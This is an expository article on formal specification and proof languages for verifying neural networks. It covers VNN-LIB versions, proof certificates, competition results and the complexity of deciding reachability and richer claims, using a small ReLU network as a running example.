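# Formal languages for proving properties of neural networks: expressiveness against the cost of checking

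## What is a proof language for neural networks, and which costs count?

A proof language for neural networks is a formal language for stating claims about a network, together with rules that a program can use to check proofs of those claims. The language determines which properties can be stated, and the rules determine what counts as a proof. The subject belongs mostly to neural network verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers try to establish properties of a network for every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

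Verification researchers have mostly studied what a network outputs, while interpretability researchers study how it arrives at those outputs. Interpretability researchers might claim, for example, that one hidden unit detects a certain property of the input, or that a few components produce a behaviour and the rest hardly matter. They usually support such claims with experiments on a sample of inputs. A proof would cover all inputs, but the language must be able to express the claim, and the proof must be feasible to produce and check.

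### A network small enough to follow by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a vector x, computes A·x + b, where A is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), except in some layers, usually the last, which leave the result unchanged. A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive, in which case it outputs the input unchanged, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

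The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of two units:

- z = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z)
- h2 = ReLU(−z)
- y = h1 + h2

The output y equals |z|, the distance between the two inputs. On the input (0.8, 0.3), z is 0.5, so h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5. On (0.2, 0.9), z is −0.7, so h1 = 0, h2 = 0.7 and y = 0.7. The numbers h1 and h2 are the hidden activations, the values that units between input and output take on a given input.

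It is rarely easy to tell what a trained network computes from its weights. Bollig compares a network that computes max(x1, x2) with another of the same shape but with untidy weights (0.33, −0.1, 1.13 and so on), and the second network's function is much harder to work out.

### How "for all inputs" becomes a search

Most claims in verification have the form "for every x in the domain, the output f(x) satisfies Q", where the domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) takes its example from ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark. Its networks model an aircraft controller that receives five measurements about an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and chooses one of five advisories. One claim is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards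 the aircraft. The domain here is a set of intervals for the five measurements.

Choosing the domain can be hard. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most tasks have no precise definition of the inputs the network will receive in practice, so people use small regions around the training examples instead. A proof over these regions doesn't establish whether the property holds outside them.

No program can try infinitely many inputs one by one, so verifiers turn the claim around. "Every input in the domain satisfies Q" is true exactly when no input in the domain violates Q. The question put to the program, the query, is therefore whether a violating input exists. For the example network, the claim "y ≤ 1 on the whole square" becomes the query "are there x1 and x2 in [0, 1] with y > 1?" If the answer is yes, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input found is a counterexample to the claim.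 If the answer is no, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the claim holds. (In VNN-LIB, the standard query format, users have to do this negation by hand.)

A verifier is a program that answers queries. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure used by a large family of verifiers. The verifier writes the network as a set of linear equations plus one constraint of the form h = ReLU(z) for each unit. It sets the ReLU constraints aside and passes the linear part to a linear-programming solver, which decides whether linear equations and inequalities have a common solution. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the whole query, because the ReLU constraints can only rule out more. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier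 picks a ReLU unit and makes a case split, creating one copy of the query with the unit on (h = z, z ≥ 0) and another with it off (h = 0, z ≤ 0). The unit is now linear in both copies, and the verifier repeats the procedure on each.

The splits form a tree, and in the worst case each unit doubles the number of leaves. The example network has two units, so its tree has at most four leaves. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, so their trees could have 2^300 leaves, or about 10^90. To avoid splits, verifiers compute bounds on the input of each unit, because a unit whose input can never be negative needs no split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit with pruning and heuristics.

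### Why a second program checks the first

A verifier is a large program that mostly uses floating-point arithmetic, so both rounding errors and ordinary bugs can produce wrong answers. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer comes with no such evidence. Some verifiers therefore write a certificate as they search. The certificate is roughly the tree of case splits with a short arithmetic contradiction at every leaf, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects it.

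A separate proof checker helps only if it is more trustworthy than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) requires the checker to be significantly simpler than the verifier and to give strong guarantees. Exact arithmetic helps with the guarantees, so *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds its certificates from rational numbers, and the solver need not be trusted. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the checker itself correct in a theorem prover.

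The worry about verifiers is justified but easy to overstate. In their 2022 experiments on ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues checked over 1.46 million proof-tree leaves, and 77 failed. A more exact solver confirmed the UNSAT answer in all 77 cases, so the verifier's answers were correct even though its proofs were faulty.

### Finding, length and checking

The cost of verifying a property can mean the time a verifier takes to find a proof, the length of the proof, or the time a checker takes to go through it. A change that reduces one of these can increase another. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports all three before and after adding a step that removes unused facts from the proof. It measures length in proof vectors, each a list of multipliers that justifies one leaf or one intermediate fact. The table gives averages for ACAS Xu and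 for CORA, a set of queries about a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Finding (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original proofs | 302,021 | 266 | 66 |
| ACAS Xu, minimized | 52,890 | 295 | 7.8 |
| CORA, original proofs | 49,202 | 1,278 | 1,633 |
| CORA, minimized | 8,820 | 1,583 | 266 |

On ACAS Xu, the extra step made finding a proof about 11% slower and checking it 88% faster. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who does each task. It would suit a company that verifies a network once and has many outsiders check the result.

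In the CORA rows, the original proofs have a sixth as many vectors as those for ACAS Xu but take about 25 times as long to check. This is presumably partly because a larger network makes each vector longer, so the number of vectors is a poor measure of proof length across networks. Checking the CORA proofs also appears to take longer than finding them, but this comparison is rough because the finding times are averaged over all queries and the checking times only over UNSAT queries.

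Length also matters because longer proofs need more memory. Without minimization, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries exceeded their 16-gigabyte memory limit. With the simplest version of minimization, none did, and the number of claims proved rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries ran out of time instead.

The three costs are still related. A long proof takes the verifier a long time to write and the checker a long time to read. But a short proof may be very hard to find. A counterexample is the extreme case, since it is only a few numbers and takes one run of the network to check, but may take hours to find.

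### Complexity classes

Complexity theory describes how the required computing resources grow, in the worst case, with the size of the network and the claim. The discussion below uses six complexity classes and problems.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. Bollig places simple queries about networks without ReLU units here, since they reduce to linear programming.
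- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "Does some input satisfy these linear constraints?" is such a problem for ReLU networks, with the input itself as the heart of the certificate.
- coNP is the mirror image, in which the "no" answers have short certificates. "Do all inputs satisfy Q?" belongs here, because one counterexample settles a "no".
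- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The typical case is a formula over true/false variables in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate.
- #P contains counting problems: how many solutions there are, where an NP problem only concerns whether there is one.
- The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. Unlike linear constraints, these can multiply one variable by another. Its difficulty lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE.

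A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Bollig shows that deciding existential claims about ReLU networks is NP-complete and deciding universal ones is coNP-complete. P concerns the time needed to find an answer, while NP and coNP concern the length of a certificate and the time needed to check it. Isac and colleagues observed in 2022 that a method that gave every UNSAT query a proof of polynomial size would show that NP equals coNP, which is an open problem and which most complexity theorists doubt. Some true claims about ReLU networks therefore probably have no short proof in any system, although claims about a particular network may still have one.

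### Four claims about the example

Here are four things one might want to prove about the network that computes |x1 − x2|.

1. An output bound: on every input in the square, y is at most 1.
2. An ablation claim: if someone fixes h2 at zero, the output stays the same on every input with x1 ≥ x2.
3. A patching claim: take two inputs, a base and a source, both with x1 ≥ x2. If someone runs the network on the base but replaces h1 with its value from the source, the output is the one the network gives on the source.
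4. A containment claim: the region of the square where h1 is active lies inside the region where h2 is inactive.

Only the output bound is about inputs and outputs alone; the other three refer to h1 and h2. To see why this matters, let a second network have hidden units g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 1), and output 2·g1 + g2 − 1. On the square, x2 − x1 + 1 is never negative, so g2 = 1 − z and the output is 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|, the same as the first network's output on every input in the domain.

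When g1 and g2 replace h1 and h2, the input (0.8, 0.3) gives g1 = g2 = 0.5. Both units are active at once, so the containment claim is false. Fixing g2 at zero moves the output from 0.5 to 0, so the ablation claim is false. Patching g1 from the source (0.9, 0.1) gives 1.1, but the network's output on the source is 0.8, so the patching claim is also false. The output bound necessarily has the same truth value for both networks.

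So no formula about the input-output function on the square can express the last three claims, because it would have to be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function. In Bollig's logic, for instance, a network appears in a formula only as the relation N(x1, x2) = y. One could cut the first network at h1 and treat the piece as a separate network, but the user would then have to remember that the piece belongs to the original, because the formula would not express it.

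### Two meanings of "strong"

People call a proof language strong in two senses, one of which is about the claims it can state. A language that has names for hidden activations is stronger in this sense than one that doesn't, even if nobody proves anything in it.

The other sense concerns which true claims the language's rules can prove. Rules are sound if they prove only true claims, and complete if they can prove every true claim the language can state. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to "NP-complete". Case splitting is sound and complete for linear claims about the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Rules that bound each unit separately are also sound and take much less computation, but they ignore the fact that units such as h1 and h2 depend on the same z, so they can't prove some true claims.

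A proof language can fail because it cannot express the claim someone wants to prove, or because the claims it can express take too much computation to check. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. For example, a faster verifier cannot check the ablation claim if the language has no formula for ablation, and adding that formula does not make the proof short.

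## What can today's specification languages say about a network?

Researchers usually write claims for a verifier in VNN-LIB, the query format that the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has used since 2021. A VNN-LIB query is a text file of constraints. The network, including its weights, is in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its four defects

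In version 1.0, the variables X0, X1 and so on stand for the components of the input, and Y0, Y1 and so on for those of the output. Users write comparisons and join them with "and" and "or". The language has no quantifiers, so users have to negate universal claims by hand. To check that "the network answers 3 on every image in this region", the user writes down the region and then a nine-way "or" stating that some other digit scores at least as high as 3.

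Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, name four defects of this format:

- It has no formal syntax, and developers of verifiers have implemented incompatible variants.
- A query covers one network with one input and one output. Claims about two networks, or about two runs of the same network, don't fit. Neither do claims about hidden units, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.
- There are no numeric types, so users can't indicate whether a claim is about floating-point numbers, which computers use, or real numbers, which many verifiers assume.
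- There is no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for which mathematical problem a query stands for. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier is correct, or that a tool that writes queries is.

Cordeiro and colleagues also complain that robustness around one image takes one line to state in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, and that a query cannot refer to a dataset.

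People have worked around VNN-LIB's limits by changing the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce descriptions of several such cases. In the benchmark LinearizeNN, the claim is that an aircraft controller's output stays within a margin of A·x + b, a linear function of its input. Its proposers, citing a limitation of VNN-LIB, added a connection that copies the input to the output and a linear layer that computes A·x + b. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the claim is that they nearly satisfy the grid's constraints, which contain sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, but ONNX does, so the proposers built the whole constraint check into the network.

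This makes the claim expressible but can leave the verifier with a harder network. On ml4acopf, the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled 68 of 69 queries, while PyRAT, which came third, settled 40. Both settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries. (Some of the ml4acopf networks are also much larger, so the extra functions are not the only difference.)

### Version 2.0

Matthew Daggitt announced the new version on the field's mailing list in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues published the paper with the formal definitions in May 2026.

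A 2.0 query consists of a version line, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. Each declaration specifies the names, numeric types and shapes of the network's inputs and outputs. The assertions compare arithmetic expressions built with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Users can multiply two variables, so constraints can be nonlinear. The grammar has no "not", but users don't need it because every comparison has an opposite in the grammar.

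Here is the output bound from the running example, y ≤ 1 on the whole square, without the version line:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line is the negated claim, and the answer is UNSAT. The answer would be SAT if that line used `>=`, because the input (1, 0) gives exactly 1.

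Under the semantics, checking a specification means deciding whether, given the network files, some values of the declared inputs make every assertion true. Only the inputs are free, and running the network determines all other values.

Version 2.0 does little to shorten queries. Assertions must refer to a tensor's components individually, so bounding each pixel of a 28-by-28 image above and below still takes 1,568 comparisons.

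### Several networks in one query

Each declared network has its own input variables, and assertions relate the networks to one another. To feed one network into another, the user asserts that the second network's input equals the first network's output. To compare two runs of one network, the user declares it twice and marks one declaration `equal-to` the other to show that both refer to the same file.

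To check the claim that raising x1 while holding x2 fixed never lowers y, the user asserts a violation of it. Two copies of the network receive the same x2, but the second receives an x1 at least as large as the first's and gives a smaller output. The answer is SAT, so the claim is false. For example, moving from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers y from 0.5 to 0.

The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer bits). Both keywords let a verifier reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, though they give no measurements.

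Version 2.0 of the standard allows isomorphic networks to have different numeric types, but both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and there are no conversions between types. An assertion therefore cannot directly compare a network's 32-bit output with the 16-bit output of its quantised copy unless the author declares everything as `real`.

### Reading hidden values

The `declare-hidden` construct gives a name to an intermediate value. In the running example, the user would add this line between the input and the output:

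```
(declare-hidden H real [2] "hidden")
```

The containment claim was that h2 is inactive wherever h1 is active. To express its negation, two assertions, `(> H[0] 0.0)` and `(> H[1] 0.0)`, replace the one about Y. The resulting query is UNSAT for the network with units h1 and h2, so the claim holds there, but SAT for the network with units g1 and g2, where (0.8, 0.3) is one counterexample. VNN-LIB 2.0 can therefore distinguish two networks that compute the same function on the square.

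Referring to a tensor by the name "hidden" is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the standard. Roy and colleagues want queries to constrain the function a network computes, so that nobody has to rewrite a query after re-exporting a model. But the name "hidden" comes from one particular ONNX file, and the query stops working if the export tool renames the tensor.

Users can read a hidden value but not set it. Suppose someone wants to prove that fixing h2 at zero doesn't change the output anywhere on the square. This is false, because at (0.2, 0.9) the output would fall from 0.7 to 0. Without h2, the output is just h1, so they might assert `(== H[1] 0.0)` and `(!= Y[0] H[0])`. The query returns UNSAT, which appears to prove the false claim, because the first assertion only restricts the query to inputs where h2 is already zero.

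This query is mistaken because an assertion about H only selects inputs. It covers only the inputs on which h2 is already zero, where fixing h2 at zero changes nothing. To ask the intended question in 2.0, someone has to edit the ONNX file so that h2 is zero on every input, then declare the edited network alongside the original.

The grammar also lacks several other things that interpretability claims may need:

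- Nested quantifiers. "For every t between 0 and 1, some input gives y = t" is true of the example network (take x1 = t and x2 = 0). A query has only a single "there exists" in front of all its assertions.
- Expectations. If inputs are uniform on the square, y averages 1/3, but VNN-LIB has no construct for an average or for a distribution. To ablate a unit to its mean, someone would have to compute the mean elsewhere and type it in.
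- Quantifiers over subgraphs. "Some three units are enough to produce this behaviour" is a claim about sets of units. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network form about 4.5 million sets of three, each of which would need its own query (and its own edited network).
- Names for weights. A query can mention what a unit computes, but not the numbers it computes with.

### Real numbers or floating point?

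Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although computers run it with rounding, so an UNSAT answer may be wrong about the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so they require whoever writes a query to permit the approximation. The verifier may ignore rounding if every variable has the type `real`, but not if the query uses a type such as `float32`.

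Choosing `real` or `float32` can change the answer. For example, a query might declare both example networks, give them equal inputs and assert that their outputs differ. With `real`, the answer is UNSAT, since both compute |x1 − x2|. With `float32`, the answer is SAT. If x1 is 2^−30 (about a billionth) and x2 is 0, the network with h1 and h2 outputs 2^−30, but the other network outputs 0. Its g2 should be 1 − 2^−30, but the closest 32-bit number is 1, and the sum 2·g1 + g2 also rounds to 1. Errors this small rarely matter, but they can change the answer when a claim only barely holds.

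A `float32` query has an exact meaning only if each ONNX operation is defined exactly. ONNX has no formal semantics, and it changes from release to release. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the documentation of ONNX's convolution operator, which describes the computation in one sentence without a formula.

Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format has to supply. The list includes numeric types, a way to refer to a node's output, a test for whether two models are isomorphic, and the function a model computes for each node. The grammar, typing rules and semantics of VNN-LIB use only what is on this list. When a new ONNX release adds a numeric type, someone has to update the theory for ONNX, but the VNN-LIB standard does not change. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that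 its parts are consistent.

However, the definition is incomplete until someone supplies the theory. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. For now, the meaning of a floating-point query depends on a description of ONNX that doesn't exist. This matters less for `real` queries about plain ReLU networks, because people are unlikely to disagree about what A·x + b and max(0, z) mean.

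### Languages above the query

Writing 1,568 comparisons by hand is tedious, so researchers have built languages that compile to queries. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two main ones, Vehicle and CAISAR.

Vehicle is a functional programming language with quantifiers, reusable definitions and types that include the size of a tensor. If someone passes an image of the wrong size to a network, the type checker catches it before any verification starts. A robustness specification in Vehicle fits on a page. It defines a valid image and a small perturbation, states that no such perturbation changes the label, and applies this condition to each image in a dataset. The compiler turns the specification into at least one query per image, and the property holds for the whole dataset only if every query is UNSAT.

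Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda for use in a proof about a larger system. Such systems need this because the surrounding program converts physical quantities into the network's input vector and converts its output back. Cordeiro and colleagues write the full program as u ∘ f ∘ e, where e converts the input, f is the network and u converts the output. A system engineer cares about the full program, but a VNN-LIB query covers only f.

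Compiling to queries has drawbacks too. Users have to trust the compiler, and nobody could have proved Vehicle 1.0's compiler correct, because its target language had no defined meaning. Vehicle's grammar has quantifiers, but a specification of the form "for every x there is a y" has no direct counterpart among queries. Vehicle also supports far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine several on one problem.

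CAISAR takes its specification language from WhyML, a typed first-order language that is easy to translate into VNN-LIB, so one specification can go to any of the leading verifiers. CAISAR's language too can refer to datasets, and it can express claims about several networks. To fit such claims into a single-network query, CAISAR moves part of the specification into the ONNX graph, which automates what was done by hand for LinearizeNN. Its types don't record tensor sizes, so some mistakes that Vehicle would catch early appear only when the program runs.

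(Cordeiro and colleagues mention two more languages. DNNP lacks quantifiers and strong typing, and NeSAL has no implementation.)

Roy and colleagues object to merging networks in this way for two reasons. The merged graph no longer records that two of its parts are copies, so the verifier can't share bounds between them. The verifier also checks a file that nobody deploys.

The seriousness of the second objection depends on the arithmetic. Over the real numbers, a correctly merged model has exactly the same counterexamples as the original claim, so the remaining concern is mainly whether to trust the program that did the merging. In floating point, the added operations can introduce rounding errors, so a proof about the merged file may not prove the original claim.

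A verifier can also merge the network and the query internally. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, combines them into a single model before it starts searching. The user's query still refers to the deployed file, but the user has to trust Agate's transformation.

### What verifiers supported in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 used VNN-LIB 2.0, but all 24 benchmarks in its regular track were also available in version 1.0, so they couldn't test what is new in 2.0. Tools that didn't support a construct in the 2.0 file used the 1.0 file instead.

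Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 queries each, existed only in 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them. Judging by their names, the benchmarks seem to cover nonlinear constraints, pairs of isomorphic networks, monotonicity and networks with several inputs, but not hidden values. The table shows how many claims each tool proved and how many it refuted with a counterexample.

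| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 |
| ACAS Xu, isomorphic | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – | – |
| ACAS Xu, monotonic | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 | – |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – | – |

Thirteen tools entered the competition, but seven have no results on any of these benchmarks. The leading tools did well, including Vibecheck, which was only a few months old and which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Every answer on the last two benchmarks was a counterexample. Those results are encouraging because they show that verifiers can read these queries and find violations, but only the first two benchmarks show that verifiers can also prove claims of the new kinds.

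The results in the cruise-control row contradict each other. α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 claims, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17, but there are only 50 queries. α,β-CROWN must therefore have disagreed with each of the other two tools on at least one query, yet none of the three received a penalty.

The explanation is probably rounding. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output missed the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool got full points, but its answer didn't count as evidence against tools that had answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The software also computes in floating point, so its verdict on claims near the boundary can depend on how it runs the network.

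The organisers aim to move fully to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027.

### Derivatives and certificates

Roy and colleagues had received proposals for two extensions, neither of which is in the 2.0 grammar. One would let queries mention a network's derivatives. A user could then state monotonicity in x1 as a property of one run of the network (the derivative of y with respect to x1 is never negative) instead of a comparison of two runs. The standard would have to define the derivative where ReLU has a kink, which in the running example is everywhere on the line x1 = x2.

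The other proposal is a standard format for certificates. As of 2026, VNN-COMP did not require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs for UNSAT answers as a "longer term goal". A tool earns ten points for an UNSAT answer without submitting evidence, and loses 150 if the answer is shown to be wrong, usually by another tool's valid counterexample.

One result shows why this is a weak check. On a benchmark of 200 robustness claims about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT finished tenth in the regular track. No tool found a counterexample, but this is weak evidence that ACT is correct, because the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases where an ordinary search finds one. They also warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a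 bug. If it produced certificates, an independent program could check whether its proofs are valid.

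## How does the cost of deciding a claim rise as the language grows?

A richer language can express more claims about the same network, and some of them take far more computation to decide. Complexity classes describe how that computation grows with both the length of the claim and the size of the network.

The length of a claim matters because a language may be able to state a property only at great length. To state that a network's output doesn't depend on the order of its m inputs, Bollig writes one condition for every possible ordering, which for ten inputs means 3,628,800 conditions. Two conditions would be enough, one stating that swapping the first two inputs never changes the output, and the other that moving every input one place along, with the last moving to the front, never changes it either. Every other reordering can be made by combining these two moves.

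### Linear constraints on inputs and outputs

The simplest useful language has linear constraints on the input and linear constraints on the output. Deciding whether some input satisfies the first set while its output satisfies the second is called the reachability problem. Katz and colleagues claimed in the 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

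One half of the proof has to show that "yes" answers have short certificates. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but nobody had shown that a suitable input with polynomially many digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLU units are on. Checking that pattern only requires solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so the input also works as a short certificate.

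The other half has to show that reachability is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Every problem in NP translates into 3SAT, so it is enough to translate 3SAT into reachability questions about networks.

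Take the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C). The network has three inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and eight hidden units in a single layer:

- For each input x, there are two units, ReLU(x − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − x). Together they give |x − 1/2|, so this is the running example with its second input fixed at 1/2. The sum is 1/2 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and smaller anywhere in between.
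- For the first clause, there is the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.
- For the second clause, there is the unit ReLU(a + c − b − 1), obtained in the same way after replacing a and c by 1 − a and 1 − c.

The output y is the sum of the first six units minus the two clause units. It can't exceed 3/2, and it reaches 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and both clauses are true. The input (1, 1, 1) does this. The input (1, 0, 1) makes the second clause false and gives 1/2, while (1/2, 1, 0) gives 1 because a is neither true nor false. An input with y = 3/2 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The construction uses 2n + m hidden units for n variables and m clauses, so reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

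The units that force inputs to be 0 or 1 are where the original construction went wrong. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. The consequence is drastic. Setting every input to 1/2 gives each clause a total of 1.5, which counts as true, so every formula would appear satisfiable. (Katz and colleagues later repaired this part themselves in a different way.)

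Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. It also stays NP-hard if each ReLU unit has only one input, as long as the network may contain other units that add values up. Limiting the number of ReLU units makes the problem easier. With k of them there are at most 2^k on/off patterns, so for a fixed k, a polynomial number of linear programs is enough to decide reachability.

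### Connectives, hidden values and extra copies

Adding "or" and "not" to the constraints leaves the problem in NP. Each "not" can be pushed inwards until it only reverses inequalities, and the certificate can include which side of each "or" is true. Deciding whether a claim holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, because the claim holds exactly when no input satisfies its negation.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that logical connectives can be encoded in the network itself. Suppose one unit has a value p that is at least 0 exactly when claim P holds, and another has a value q that is at least 0 exactly when claim Q holds. Then −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is at least 0 exactly when both claims hold. Negation takes one extra input ε, restricted to positive values, because p < 0 exactly when −ε − p ≥ 0 for some such ε.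 The enlarged network grows only in proportion to the combined size of the original network and the formula. This generalizes what benchmark proposers did by hand when VNN-LIB could not express their claims.

Allowing claims about hidden values also adds little difficulty by this measure. The linear program in Sälzer and Lange's proof already has a variable for the output of every unit, so a constraint such as h2 > 0 adds only one inequality, and the proof holds without changes.

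Existential queries also remain in NP when the language can compare a fixed number of networks, or of runs of one network. Two copies side by side form one larger network with twice as many inputs and units, and a linear constraint can set any input of one equal to any input of the other. An edited copy, for example one in which h2 is fixed at zero, is just another network, so it can be compared in the same way.

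Comparing two copies of a network can still take much more computation than checking one. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units, so the worst-case number of on/off patterns rises from 2^300 to 2^600. The complexity class doesn't change, because the input only doubles in size, but the difference matters to a user whose verifier already runs for an hour.

### Nested quantifiers

The claim "for every t between 0 and 1, some input gives y = t", which no single VNN-LIB query can express, has a different logical form from the claims above. A counterexample would be a value of t that no input produces. Presenting that t isn't enough to refute the claim, because someone still has to prove that no input produces it, which is itself a universal claim.

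Bollig's logic allows such nesting without limit. An example is surjectivity, the property that every output vector comes from some input. Injectivity, the property that different inputs give different outputs, needs only "for all" and two mentions of the network. Bollig shows that these claims are decidable for ReLU networks by replacing each mention of a network with a formula of linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities with quantifiers over real numbers. A ReLU unit becomes an "or" between its on and off cases, and quantified variables stand for the hidden values passed between layers. The translation takes polynomial time.

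A finite automaton then decides the resulting formula. It reads real numbers as infinite strings of digits and accepts those that make the formula true. "Or" corresponds to taking the union of two automata, "there exists" to hiding one of the numbers, and "not" to building an automaton that accepts everything the old one rejects. Negation can make an automaton exponentially larger, and the procedure must repeat it for nested quantifiers. The procedure proves that an algorithm exists, but it isn't practical for verification.

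Quantifiers alone can make claims hard to decide. If each variable is restricted to 0 or 1, the logic contains every true/false formula in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate, and deciding those formulas is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Deciding claims with unlimited quantifier nesting is therefore PSPACE-hard, even when the network is trivial. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, with one level for each additional alternation. In 2022, Sälzer and Lange left open whether deciding network claims with a fixed number of alternations is complete for the matching level.

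### Multiplication

All these results depend on linearity. A network with units that square their input can multiply two values, because a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. Queries about it can then express any system of polynomial equations. A query language that lets users multiply variables, as VNN-LIB 2.0 does, has the same effect even for a network that only copies its input.

These problems belong to the existential theory of the reals. The complexity class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding this theory in polynomial time. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the class and lists Wurm's 2023 result that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for many nonlinear activation functions.

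Some problems in ∃ℝ seem to lack short certificates. The solutions of x² = 2 are irrational, so nobody can write them out in full in digits. Repeated squaring can also make a solution very long. Starting from 2, thirty squarings produce a number with over a billion binary digits. Schaefer and colleagues report that researchers do not know whether comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with a whole number is in NP. ∃ℝ could equal NP, though most researchers consider this unlikely.

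ReLU networks also lead to ∃ℝ when the weights are unknown, as in training. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies whether some choice of weights makes a network fit given data. For ReLU networks, this problem is ∃ℝ-complete because unknown weights in one layer multiply unknown values from the layer before. In verification, the weights are constants, so each layer is linear apart from its ReLU units. Hardness results about training therefore don't carry over to verification, but they indicate how hard claims would be to decide in a language that let them range over possible weights.

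### Sigmoid and other exponential functions

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1), and the related function tanh contain the exponential function, which no polynomial equation defines. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function, and the question is still open.

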